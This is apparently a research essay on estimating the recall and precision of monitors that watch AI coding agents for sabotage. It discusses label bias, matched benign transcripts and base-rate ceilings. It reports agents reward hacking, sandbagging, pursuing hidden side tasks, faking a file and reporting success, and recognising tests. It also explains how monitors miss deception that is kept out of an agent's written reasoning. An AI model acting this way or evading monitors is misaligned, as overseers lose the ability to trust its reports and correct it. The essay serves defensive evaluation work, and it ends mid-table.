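OpenAI has used employee reports to check a monitor. In March 2026 it described a system that reviews its internal coding agents after each session, including their written reasoning. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system had covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and left less than 0.1% of the traffic unmonitored. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation led to an alert at the highest severity, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately.

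GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from a monitor flagging every reported case if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. In the earlier example of obvious and subtle sabotage, if staff reported only the obvious cases, measured recall would be about 95% instead of the true 72.5%. Having few reports also makes the estimate imprecise. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor flagged all ten, the 95% interval for recall on reported cases would still extend down to about 72%.

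There is also direct evidence that employees miss incidents. OpenAI's monitor found additional incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and Anthropic reports that its monitoring found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had detected by other means. A test set made only of employee reports would have left those cases out.

OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended traffic, and that it needs more targeted tests and red-teaming to do so. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real use in several respects. Many of the 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate red-teaming, so dividing 1,000 by the number of runs would overstate the flag rate for ordinary work. There were no alerts at the highest level, but this puts an upper limit on how common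 scheming is only if the monitor would have caught it.

Employee reports can also bias recall downward, because people notice damage, while a sabotage detector may look for signs of intent. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. Anthropic's monitor flagged individual exchanges, but a later filter did not pass the incidents on to researchers, probably because it focuses on high-risk behavior. A labeled set full of accidents like these would make a detector look worse at catching deliberate sabotage than it is.

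The same caution applies to the seven internal transcripts in the table above, which showed reckless behavior or a security risk. The current monitor flagged five of the seven and all of the synthetic transcripts, while an earlier version flagged six of the seven and 92% of the synthetic ones. The 95% interval for five out of seven is about 36% to 92%, so the current monitor probably catches a smaller share of these cases than of synthetic ones, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Recklessness is also different from scheming, so a monitor's recall may differ between them.

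Public collections of incidents add another round of selection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. A case can appear there only if someone notices and documents it and the evidence is fairly clear. A detector that does well on such a list might still do badly on ambiguous cases.

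Real incidents have an advantage over staged ones, because an agent that takes consequential actions reveals more about its beliefs than a chatbot playing a role. But Smith and colleagues warn that real incidents are often no easier to label, since there are more possible explanations for what the agent did. In 2025, they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. If so, this source would contain no positives for a detector of strategic deception, however many incidents staff reported.

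### Cases that a search finds

The best-documented set of this kind is MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which METR built to test its own monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks:

| Group | Transcripts | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted misbehavior | 171 | Searches and earlier labeling, then manual review |
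| Prompted misbehavior | 1,505 | Instructions to the model, then manual review |
| Reviewed benign | 1,014 | Manual review |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No sign of misbehavior, no manual review |

Most of the unprompted cases are reward hacking, which means exploiting a task in a way its designers did not intend. METR found them by looking for anomalous scores and searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", with some help from AI classifiers. It also looked for unprompted sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but found none, so all the sandbagging runs come from instructing a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A second model then edited the written reasoning to remove mentions of those instructions.

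METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign transcripts, or about 490, are mislabeled. That is nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases it labeled. If the mislabeled transcripts contain similar misbehavior, METR found only about a quarter of the cases. The estimate is rough because METR extrapolated it from the transcripts it had reviewed. Many of the missed cases may also be minor. METR reports its monitor results only on reviewed transcripts, and it warns against treating the share of positives as a base rate, since some tasks were more likely than others to produce anomalous scores or be reviewed.

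The best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall was 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. In the reward-hacking examples, models mostly chose to misbehave on their own, while in the sandbagging examples METR mostly asked them to, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which is harder to detect in real use. METR describes its prompted examples as often obvious, and says that a good score on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

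The search methods are likely to bias recall by different amounts. An agent that writes "this is a hack" is easy to catch, both by keyword search and by any monitor that reads the text. A search for anomalous scores doesn't depend on the agent's words, so it can find cases that a monitor misses. METR's monitors failed to flag a few obvious reward hacks that METR discovered by other means. In one case, the monitor gave the lowest possible score and wrote that the agent had made only legitimate improvements. But a search for suspiciously good scores doesn't help find sandbagging, because the agent may get an ordinary score that is lower than it could have been.

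When misbehavior is found by keyword search, SAR can hold exactly without being useful. If reviewers read every match, the labeling propensity depends only on whether the transcript contains the keyword, which is a recorded feature. But the propensity is zero for misbehavior without the keyword, so weighting can't make up for the missing cases.

### When the detector helped find the positives

The problem is worse when the labeled positives come from the detector under test. If reviewers read only what the detector flags, every case they confirm is one it flagged, so its measured recall is 100% no matter how many cases it misses.

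Usually only some of the positives come from the detector. Suppose the company in the running example had found its 200 confirmed positives in ordinary traffic instead of through red-teaming. Detector A's flags led reviewers to 120 of them, and the other 80 would have come to light anyway. The two detectors flag these numbers:

| | Found only through A | Found independently | Measured recall | Recall on independent cases |
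|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 | 80 | | |
| Flagged by A | 120 | 60 | 90% | 75% |
| Flagged by B | 96 | 64 | 80% | 80% |

On the full list, A looks better by ten percentage points, but on the cases A did not help find, B is better by five. A company that tests each new detector on cases its old one found will therefore tend to keep the old one. It can avoid this by recording how each positive was first found and measuring recall only on cases found without the old detector's help. Cases A flagged but staff also reported on their own should stay in the test, because removing them would make A look worse than it is.

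Using a different detector to find the positives only partly solves the problem, because two monitors that use the same model or similar instructions probably miss many of the same cases. For example, Anthropic's widest scan found four cybersecurity incidents, all of which had turned up in earlier scans, so it provides only weak evidence about incidents that none of the scans would catch. Staff had come across the transcripts behind the fourth incident while collecting material to share with METR.

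A better check is to choose some transcripts without using any model's scores. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading training and evaluation transcripts, and they chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or similar methods. They did not see many important misses. This is useful evidence about common failures, but tens of hours of reading covers only a tiny part of the traffic.

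How much of each type of traffic the monitor reads affects labeling, and the company can correct for this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor sampled 25% of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

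The SAR assumption fits well when sampling rates are known. Suppose a monitor reads 25% of coding transcripts and 0.2% of the rest, and reviewers confirm 20 cases of misbehavior among the coding transcripts and 2 among the others. Under the weighting formula, these represent 80 and 1,000 cases. A new detector that flags all 20 coding cases and 1 of the other 2 has a raw recall of 21 out of 22, or 95%, but a weighted recall of 580 out of 1,080, or 54%. The raw recall mostly reflects coding transcripts, although most of the misbehavior seems to be in the rest. The weighted recall is very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on two transcripts, and neither figure accounts for misbehavior in transcripts that the monitor read but didn't flag.

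### Cases where the written reasoning admits the intent

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes they state a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such transcripts generally unambiguous, which makes them attractive as confirmed positives, since role-play and reflexes make other cases harder to label. But they object that labeling by the reasoning alone counts deception as benign whenever the reasoning doesn't state it.

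Suppose traffic contains 100 deceptive transcripts, of which 60 include an admission and 40 do not. Detector A has learned to respond to statements of intent, while detector B responds to something that both groups share:

| | Flagged with admission (of 60) | Flagged without (of 40) | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 8 | 90% | 62% |
| B | 48 | 32 | 80% | 80% |

The labels also turn 8 of A's correct flags and 32 of B's into false alarms. B therefore looks worse on both counts, although it catches 18 more deceptive transcripts. In PU data, the 40 mislabeled transcripts would stay unlabeled, which avoids the false alarms but leaves the measured recall just as wrong.

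This case is formally the same as the keyword search. The written reasoning is part of the record, so SAR may hold, but the propensity is zero wherever the model did not state its intent. The earlier bounds for sabotage that can't get a label therefore apply, with u as the share of deception in which the model doesn't state its intent.

In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought u was probably small for elaborate deception, because models were much less capable when they couldn't reason in writing. The most sophisticated examples they knew of all involved written plans. They recognized that these examples are partly circular evidence, since researchers who rely on written plans to identify deception would have missed deception without them. They also gave reasons to expect u to grow. Models may become able to do more planning without writing it down, to encode their plans in innocent-looking text,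 or to reason in a form other than language. A capable model might also work out that it should keep a deceptive plan out of its written reasoning.

How much this affects measured recall depends on whether the detector relies on the admission. Anthropic tested this with its monitor that reads only an agent's own writing. The monitor flagged 96% of a set of conversations, chosen for their stealth, in which agents pursued a hidden side task. It flagged 97% of such conversations after researchers removed direct discussion of the side task from the agents' reasoning. This is good evidence that the monitor doesn't depend on open confessions in this setting. But the agents still reasoned in writing about the steps they took, so the test doesn't cover a model that plans silently.

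When METR hid all the reasoning from its monitors, detection of reward hacking changed little, since the cheating also appears in the agent's code, although METR had few such runs to compare. Detection of sandbagging became clearly worse, because some of the labeled behavior appeared only in the reasoning. A company that labels transcripts by their reasoning could run the same test on its own detector. If recall falls sharply without the reasoning, the detector would probably do badly on deception that the agent's reasoning doesn't reveal.

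### Assumptions and biases by source

When a labeled set mixes sources, its overall recall depends on the proportions. In MALT there are almost nine prompted cases for every unprompted one, and a single recall figure for all of them would mostly describe misbehavior that METR had requested. The company should therefore report recall separately for each source and interpret each figure with its likely bias in mind:

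| Source of confirmed positives | What drives the chance of a label | Which assumption fits | Measured recall is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team staging examples | What the team thinks of and can get a model to do | SAR at best, within each kind of scenario | Too high |
| Red team trying to beat the detector | Whether the detector misses the case | Neither | Too low |
| Models trained to misbehave | What developers can train and confirm | SCAR within one organism, neither beyond it | Too high for text monitors, unclear for probes |
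| Reports from staff or users | Visible damage, attention, willingness to report | Neither | Too high for deliberate sabotage, unless the reports are mostly accidents |
| Keyword search | Telltale words | SAR, with zero propensity where the words are absent | Too high for detectors that read text |
| Search for anomalous scores | Whether cheating succeeded conspicuously | SAR if the scores are on record, with zero propensity for ordinary scores | Less biased for reward hacking, uninformative for sandbagging |
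| The detector under test | Whether the detector flagged the case | SAR, with zero propensity below the threshold | 100% by construction |
| Another detector | Whether that detector flagged the case | SAR, with zero propensity below its threshold | Too high if the two share blind spots |
| Admission in written reasoning | Whether the model states its intent | SAR, with zero propensity for unspoken intent | Too high, most of all for detectors that read the reasoning |

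## What is lost without matched benign transcripts

A company that reports recall separately for each source still has to compare staged sabotage with ordinary traffic, and the two differ in much more than the misbehavior. The red team chooses the tasks, writes the prompts and may use only one or two models. Its transcripts are often shorter than real ones and may contain signs of a test, such as an invented company or a secret instruction. A detector can score well by responding to any of these differences.

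### A detector that recognizes tests

Suppose the company tries a third detector, T, which has learned only to recognize the red team's test environment. T flags 190 of the 200 red-team transcripts and 500 of the million from ordinary use. Its apparent recall is 95%, its flag rate is 0.05%, and its r/q is 1,900, more than twice detector A's 900. Its combined score, r²/q, is 1,805, higher than B's 1,600 and A's 810.

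If SCAR held and the base rate were 1 in 10,000, T would catch 95 of the 100 acts of sabotage in the traffic and raise 405 false alarms. But T may catch none, because real sabotage doesn't happen in the red team's test environment. All 500 flags would then be false alarms on ordinary transcripts that look like tests, such as those of a developer trying out an agent on made-up data.

Here is how often A and T might flag four kinds of transcript, if A does as well on real sabotage as on staged sabotage:

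| Kind of transcript | Flagged by A | Flagged by T | In the company's PU data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sabotage | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| All ordinary traffic | 0.1% | 0.05% | Yes |
| Benign work in the test environment | 3% | 95% | No |
| Real sabotage in the traffic | 90% | 0% | No |

The company can measure only the first two rows, and T looks better in both. Collecting a hundred times as many transcripts of the same two kinds would only reduce the margins of error on those two rates. Sabotage outside the test environment has a labeling propensity of zero. If all real sabotage is of that kind, the labeled cases put no limits on recall.

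A classifier trained to separate red-team transcripts from ordinary traffic will use whatever separates them most easily, whether or not its developers intended that. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that spam and honesty probes trained on only one to ten positive examples did better on average when the training set included many negative ones. Adding negatives is riskier when the positives come from a red team and the negatives from ordinary use, because more traffic also makes it easier for the probe to learn what traffic looks like.

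Access to more of the model's internals may not prevent this either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on varying numbers of a model's layers. Using more layers did not always help on types of lie that were absent from the training data, possibly because the additional layers also carry features peculiar to that data.

### What a matched benign set adds

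A matched benign set consists of confirmed benign transcripts from the same tasks, models and settings as the confirmed positives, differing only in that they lack the misbehavior. The company could make one by rerunning each red-team scenario without the instruction to sabotage, provided it trusts the model not to misbehave unprompted. Running the detectors on this set fills in the third row of the table. If T flags 190 of 200 matched benign transcripts and A flags 6, the company knows that T is responding to the setting.

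Very few transcripts are enough to expose a shortcut as complete as T's. If T flagged 19 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-positive rate in the test environment would be about 76% to 99%. Partial shortcuts take more transcripts to expose. For A's 6 out of 200, the interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%.

The matched set also measures false alarms on benign work that resembles sabotage. An agent may delete files because the user asked it to, or switch off a security check to find a bug. Such work may be so rare in overall traffic that a detector could flag all of it and still have a low flag rate. But a customer who uses agents mainly for system administration would see those false alarms often.

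The company can also build matched pairs from ordinary transcripts by having a model rewrite a few steps as sabotage. T would flag almost none of the rewritten transcripts. The rewriting may leave traces that a detector could pick up, so the company should have the same model rewrite other transcripts harmlessly and check that the detector doesn't flag them.

Passing a matched test doesn't prove that a detector will catch real sabotage. The detector might respond to the clumsy way instructed models misbehave, which appears in the staged positives but not in the matched benign transcripts. Such a detector would do well in the first three rows of the table and still fail in the fourth.

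### Why the matched rate is not the deployment rate

A's 3% false-positive rate was measured on matched transcripts that were confirmed benign. The company chose them to resemble sabotage, so they are harder to classify than ordinary transcripts, and the 3% shouldn't be used to calculate A's precision in the traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a 3% false-positive rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms in the million transcripts while A caught 90 acts of sabotage, for a precision of 0.3%. But A raised only 1,000 flags in total, so its false-positive rate in the traffic must be far below 3%.

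Together, the two rates limit how much of the traffic can be benign work like that in the matched set. If this work makes up a share h of the traffic, and A flags 3% of it, it alone produces flags at a rate of 3% × h. A flags only 0.1% of all traffic, so h is at most 1 in 30. If h is 1%, such work accounts for about 300 of A's 1,000 flags.

The matched rate can also be too low, because ordinary traffic includes languages, tools and kinds of work that the red team never thought of, and some of these may set off the detector. It is also imprecise with only 200 matched transcripts. Even if A had flagged none of them, the interval for its false-positive rate would extend to about 1.9%, while the flag rate already puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate in the traffic. In either case, precision remains unknown without the base rate.

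### Benign steps from agents with and without a side task

Hollinsworth and colleagues made a large matched comparison by running agents with and without a hidden side task. The simulated tasks came from SHADE-Arena, which includes jobs such as paying bills and updating a spam filter, and BashArena, which consists of system administration and programming.

In 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, they ran each model 25 times with the side task and 25 times without it, for 700 episodes per model. In BashArena, they ran 628 tasks once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, for 3,140 episodes per model. They scored every step of an episode separately, and counted a step as positive from the moment a language-model judge first saw work on the side task. The earlier steps of the same episode were negative, as was every step of an honest episode. For Qwen3.5-397B, one of the agents, this gave:

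| | Honest steps | Steps before the side task | Steps from its start onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 11,021 | 5,875 | 4,807 |
| BashArena | 48,672 | 56,084 | 86,290 |

The two kinds of negative step, those from honest episodes and those before a side task begins, rule out different shortcuts. In BashArena, agents with a side task had a system prompt that cast them as expert penetration testers, while honest agents had a generic one. A detector that picked up traces of the prompt could separate the two kinds of episode perfectly, regardless of what the agent did. Its false-positive rate would be zero on honest steps alone, but 54% for this agent if the earlier steps of side-task episodes were included. A detector could also do well on side-task episodes by flagging late steps, since the side task comes after the earlier negative steps. Testing it on honest episodes would reveal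 this, because it would wrongly flag their late steps too. A detector that flagged only late steps under the penetration-tester prompt would still do fairly well, because neither kind of negative step has both features.

On Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest probe had an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged about 73% of positive steps in each. These results are better evidence than a comparison with unlabeled traffic, because a detector like T would have flagged the honest episodes too. But recall at that false-positive rate varied greatly. The same type of probe caught 29% of positive steps from Nemotron-3 Ultra in SHADE-Arena and 92% of those from Kimi K3 in BashArena.

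The 1% is also a share of steps, so it can't be compared with the running example's 0.1%, which is a share of transcripts. Qwen's honest BashArena episodes averaged 78 steps, so flagging 1% of those steps would produce about 0.8 false alarms per honest episode, though these might be concentrated in a few episodes or spread over most of them. The researchers set each threshold on the same negative steps they used to measure false positives, so the rate was 1% by construction and could be higher on new data.

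The general follow-up question mentioned earlier, whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, worked well in SHADE-Arena but caused false alarms on long episodes. This is probably because an agent working honestly for 80 steps usually does something the user didn't spell out. In BashArena, the researchers had to ask about "a hidden side task" instead, which raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.07 for Qwen and Nemotron and by up to 0.12 for Kimi K3. The more specific question helps in a test where every positive involves a side task, but real sabotage may consist of doing the main task badly, which that question could miss.

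Honest agents often did things that looked like sabotage. Of the 628 BashArena tasks, 610 involved a database server that the agent could reach only by changing the firewall's settings. One of the four side tasks was to disable the firewall, and some honest agents turned it off while looking for a bug and restored it afterward. The judge, which saw one step at a time, labeled at least one step as side-task work in 7% to 24% of honest episodes, depending on the agent. Nearly all of these labels concerned the firewall. Hollinsworth and colleagues still counted these steps as benign because the agents had no side task, so their false-positive rates cover the honest work that is easiest to mistake for sabotage.

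A simple keyword search shows how a shortcut can survive this matching. Agents with a side task sometimes revealed it with phrases such as "side task" or "red team". A search for these phrases found up to 423 of Qwen's 628 episodes for one side task, but no more than 24 of Kimi K3's episodes for any side task. It matched only one of the 1,881 honest episodes from all three agents. With 67% recall and almost no false alarms, it would be an excellent detector for Qwen by the usual measures. But it worked because the prompt had told the agent about its side task, and a model that sabotages its work without such a prompt has no reason to use those words.

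Scoring single steps also leaves out sabotage that has no clear beginning. The researchers dropped one public scenario because its side task was to shift the proportion of airline bookings, which no single action accomplishes. They also excluded side-task episodes in which the judge found no side-task step. In a scenario about allocating money to charities, Kimi K3 completed the side task in 24 of 25 episodes, but the judge marked a starting point in only 4. The reported recall therefore leaves out most of that agent's sabotage in that scenario.

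In the paper's most closely matched transcripts, the system prompts differ by one line. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, if its system prompt said the customer was on the enterprise tier, and to behave normally if it said the free tier. The model denied this goal on both tiers, but the denial was a lie only on the enterprise tier. At a 2% false-positive rate, a probe flagged 94% of the enterprise-tier denials and 2% of the free-tier ones. The probe was not simply responding to the subject of Bird Labs, which both sets of denials share, or to the word "enterprise", because the false-positive rate was measured on enterprise conversations in which the model truthfully denied other goals.

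### Benign counterparts for agents under pressure

In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues pressure agents to misreport their work, for example by making a file unreadable or sending a notice that threatens the agent's future use. Each of the 477 tasks has a twin without the pressure. The twins help test whether pressure leads to deception, but they are not a complete matched benign set. A detector could separate the two versions by recognizing the threatening notice, and an agent can misreport its work without pressure. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a language-model auditor to check each report against the agent's own record.

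A closer match for a deceptive transcript is one where an agent faced the same pressure and was honest. In one task, a user asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original label's name, emailed it and reported success. A detector that flags both transcripts is responding to the broken attachment or the task.

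Matching by model also matters, because the auditor found deception much more often in some of the nine models than in others. It found deception in 114 of 459 trajectories (complete records of a task) from Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 from Claude Opus 5. If the results from all nine models were pooled, a "detector" that flagged everything by Gemini 3.1 Pro and nothing else would catch 27% of the deceptive trajectories and wrongly flag 9% of the honest ones. It would look considerably better than chance even though it only identified which model produced the trajectory.

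Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their probe experiment by testing only on Gemini trajectories. They fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The best probe looked for falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. The test set had 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories, and the AUC was 0.979. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold, which the researchers set by the share of neutral turns that the probe flagged:

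| Neutral turns flagged | Deceptive trajectories caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 9% to 34% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 41% to 71% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91% to 100% |

A detector can have an AUC this high and still have low recall, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag far too many transcripts. Suppose a detector with the first row's recall ran on the company's million transcripts and falsely flagged 1% of them. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch 19 acts of sabotage.

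The table also mixes two units, because recall is per trajectory and the false-positive rate is per turn. Trajectories average about 16 turns, so if each neutral turn independently had a 2% chance of being flagged, about 28% of honest trajectories would contain a false alarm. The AUC of 0.979 suggests that the share is at most about 5%, assuming that it compares whole trajectories, as the sample sizes suggest. At the 2% threshold, 43% of deceptive trajectories are missed, and each of them ranks below every flagged honest trajectory. If more than about 5% of honest trajectories were flagged, these misrankings alone would push the AUC below 0.979. If that bound holds, false alarms are concentrated in a few trajectories, so a company has to measure its rate per transcript rather than calculate it from the rate per turn.

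### When the model suspects a test

A detector can pick up signs of a test from the model itself. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If this suspicion shows in the model's activations, a probe trained on test transcripts and ordinary traffic could learn to detect the suspicion instead of sabotage, which would make it easy to build Detector T by accident.

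Removing transcripts in which the model mentions a test would not solve the problem, because most of those in which it suspects one would remain. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

A matched benign set helps here if the model is equally suspicious of being tested in both halves. It may not be, because the feature that prompts the misbehavior may also reveal the test. An agent with a secret side task has more reason to suspect a test than one with only the main task. An evaluator can compare how often the model mentions a test in each half, though this misses unspoken suspicion. She could also train a separate probe to distinguish known tests from ordinary use and check whether its scores differ between the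 halves. If they do, she can compare the sabotage detector's flags on bad and benign transcripts that have similar probe scores.

Matching can't show what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. AISI found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If nearly every staged transcript comes from a model that suspects a test, evaluators have almost no examples of sabotage by an unsuspecting one. Recall on such sabotage could be higher than on the staged transcripts, because the model takes less care to hide it, or lower, because the detector relied on signs of suspicion. AISI expects such problems to get worse. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that many of the properties that make it possible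 to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### If only the positives shift

One line of PU research accepts that the labeled positives may look nothing like the ones that matter. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, assume instead that the benign class stays the same. Their method needs two sets of unlabeled cases, such as last year's traffic and this year's, and the base rate in each. One version has three steps:

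1. Train a classifier on the labeled positives and the old traffic to estimate how likely each old transcript is to be benign.
2. Weight the old transcripts by these probabilities, so that together they stand in for a sample of benign transcripts.
3. Train a second classifier on the stand-in and the new traffic. Because benign transcripts are the same in both years, anything the new traffic has in excess must come from the new positives.

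Hammoudeh and Lowd use this subtraction to train classifiers, but it could also estimate the recall of an existing detector. If f is the false-positive rate in the old traffic, and q and π are the flag rate and base rate in the new traffic, then

r = (q − (1 − π)f) / π

Suppose last year's traffic contained almost no sabotage, and detector A flagged 910 of a million transcripts. This year the base rate is 1 in 10,000, so a million transcripts contain 100 acts of sabotage, and A flagged 1,000. Under the formula, the 90 additional flags are all due to sabotage, which gives A an estimated recall of 90%. If T flagged 500 transcripts in both years, its estimated recall would be about zero. In principle, the method could therefore show that T fails to detect sabotage without any matched benign transcripts.

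In practice, chance variation in flag counts of around 1,000 would hide misbehavior this rare, and a 95% interval for A's recall would run from about 4% to well over 100%. The estimate is just as sensitive to changes in benign work. If A's false-positive rate had risen from 0.091% to 0.100%, that would explain all 90 additional flags, and A might have caught no sabotage.

The method does well on common positives when its assumption holds. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the negatives were 0s and 2s, the labeled positives were 1s and 3s, and the positives in the test set were 5s and 7s. Hammoudeh and Lowd's three methods misclassified 3% to 4% of the digits. Two earlier methods misclassified 17% and 31%, and a classifier trained on labeled data from the test distribution misclassified 1%.

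Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a shift in the benign class by training on spam and legitimate email from a 2005 collection and testing on one from 2007. The legitimate messages in the first collection came largely from the company Enron, and most of those in the second came from a university server. Their methods had error rates of 25% to 33%, compared with 35% to 41% for earlier methods, 50% for guessing, and 0.6% for a classifier with labels from the 2007 collection. They note that if both classes can shift arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

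They argue that spammers and malware authors change their methods much faster than ordinary users change theirs. This is less plausible for AI agents, because a new model changes benign transcripts as well as bad ones. It may write differently, work for longer and attract users with harder tasks. The assumption also fails if the company uses its test environment in place of last year's traffic, since benign work there differs from benign work in ordinary use. The assumption is most plausible for the same model and product a few days apart, but then there is usually little reason to expect the sabotage to have changed either.

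## Estimating how common misbehavior is in unlabeled traffic

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method requires the base rate π, and so does every formula for precision. PU researchers have developed many methods for estimating π, usually called "class prior estimation" or "mixture proportion estimation". But without further assumptions, a company can't work out π from confirmed positives and unlabeled traffic, however many transcripts it collects.

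### Many base rates fit the same traffic

Ordinary traffic is a mixture of bad and benign transcripts:

traffic = π × bad + (1 − π) × benign

The company has a sample of the traffic and, if SCAR holds, a sample of the bad transcripts. It has no sample of the benign ones. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, show in two lines why this isn't enough. Pick any base rate π′ below the true one and count the surplus bad transcripts as benign. The benign distribution becomes

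benign′ = [(π − π′) × bad + (1 − π) × benign] / (1 − π′)

Mixing this with the bad transcripts in the proportion π′ gives exactly the same traffic as before.

Suppose the million transcripts really contain 100 acts of sabotage. These three accounts of them fit the company's data equally well:

| Acts of sabotage | Benign transcripts that look just like sabotage | A's correct flags | A's false alarms | A's precision |
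|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 910 | 9% |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 955 | 4.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

The rows contain the same transcripts and differ only in the true labels, so no detector can tell the rows apart. Even the last row could be true, because careless work can look exactly like sabotage, as with the missing security check discussed earlier.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, prove that a base rate of zero always fits the data. So if the company collected its positives separately from the traffic, PU data alone can never show that a detector's precision is above zero, even if SCAR holds and the detector's recall is perfect.

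Positives found in the traffic rule out a π of zero, because π is at least their share of the traffic. If reviewers confirm sabotage in 5 of A's 1,000 flagged transcripts, π is at least 5 in a million and A's precision is at least 0.5%. Anthropic found four cybersecurity incidents among about 481 million transcripts, so the rate of such incidents in those transcripts was at least about 1 in 120 million.

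The share of traffic labeled as sabotage is only a lower bound on the base rate. We can't tell from it how much higher the base rate is, because few labels may mean that sabotage is rare or that reviewers seldom find it.

### A ceiling from every region of the data

SCAR does give an upper limit. Take any region S of the data, meaning any set of transcripts that the company can define by their features. Bad transcripts make up a share π of the traffic. Under SCAR, the share of them that falls in S is the same as for the confirmed positives. The traffic in S has to be at least large enough to hold them, so

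π ≤ (share of traffic in S) / (share of confirmed positives in S)

The transcripts a detector flags are one such region, and their ratio is the earlier cap q/r. The smallest ratio over all possible regions is the lowest cap the data can give. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) proves that every base rate above zero and up to this cap fits the data, and that no higher rate does.

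They also prove that any score computed from the data gives a valid ceiling, although a poor score may give a needlessly high one. Detector B's ceiling of 1 in 2,000 therefore also applied to detector A and limited its precision to 45%.

Combining detectors may lower the upper bound further. If 150 of the 200 red-team transcripts were flagged by both A and B, but only 120 of the million ordinary ones were, the ratio for that region would be 0.00012 / 0.75, or 1 in 6,250. A's precision would then be at most about 14%. The company should choose the region using one half of its data and compute the ratio on the other half, because the smallest of a thousand ratios is probably low partly by chance. Sampling error also raises B's upper bound slightly, to about 1 in 1,700 if we use the unfavorable ends of the 95% intervals for B's recall and its flag count.

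### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling covers only misbehavior that resembles the confirmed positives. Suppose 120 of the red-team transcripts mention a company the red team invented, and no ordinary transcript does. The ratio for this region is zero, so the formula implies that the traffic contains no sabotage. But the zero results from the red team's use of an invented company, and ordinary traffic could still contain sabotage.

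An automated search for the smallest ratio tends to find regions like this one, because signs of a test separate red-team transcripts from ordinary traffic better than anything else does. With staged positives, the search looks for where SCAR fails worst. Detector T, which recognizes the test environment, happens to give a harmless ceiling of 1 in 1,900. A sharper version that flagged 190 red-team transcripts and only 5 ordinary ones would give a ceiling of 1 in 190,000 that had nothing to do with sabotage. A company is safer using only detectors that have passed a test on matched benign transcripts.

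If the company guesses how much sabotage is unlike its positives, it can adjust the ceiling. Let u again be the share of bad transcripts that can never get a label. The ceiling applies only to the remaining bad transcripts, so π is at most the ceiling divided by 1 − u. With u = 30%, B's limit rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,400. Without an upper limit on u, the company can't put a ceiling on sabotage as a whole.

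### Assumptions that turn the ceiling into an estimate

Most estimators of the base rate calculate the ceiling and report it as π. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the exact relation between the two. Let g be the largest share of the benign distribution that could consist of transcripts distributed just like the bad ones. Then

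lowest ceiling = π + (1 − π)g

The estimate is right if g is zero and too high otherwise. Bekker and Davis rank the assumptions that make g zero from strongest to weakest. These are the main ones:

| Assumption | Exact statement | What it requires of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
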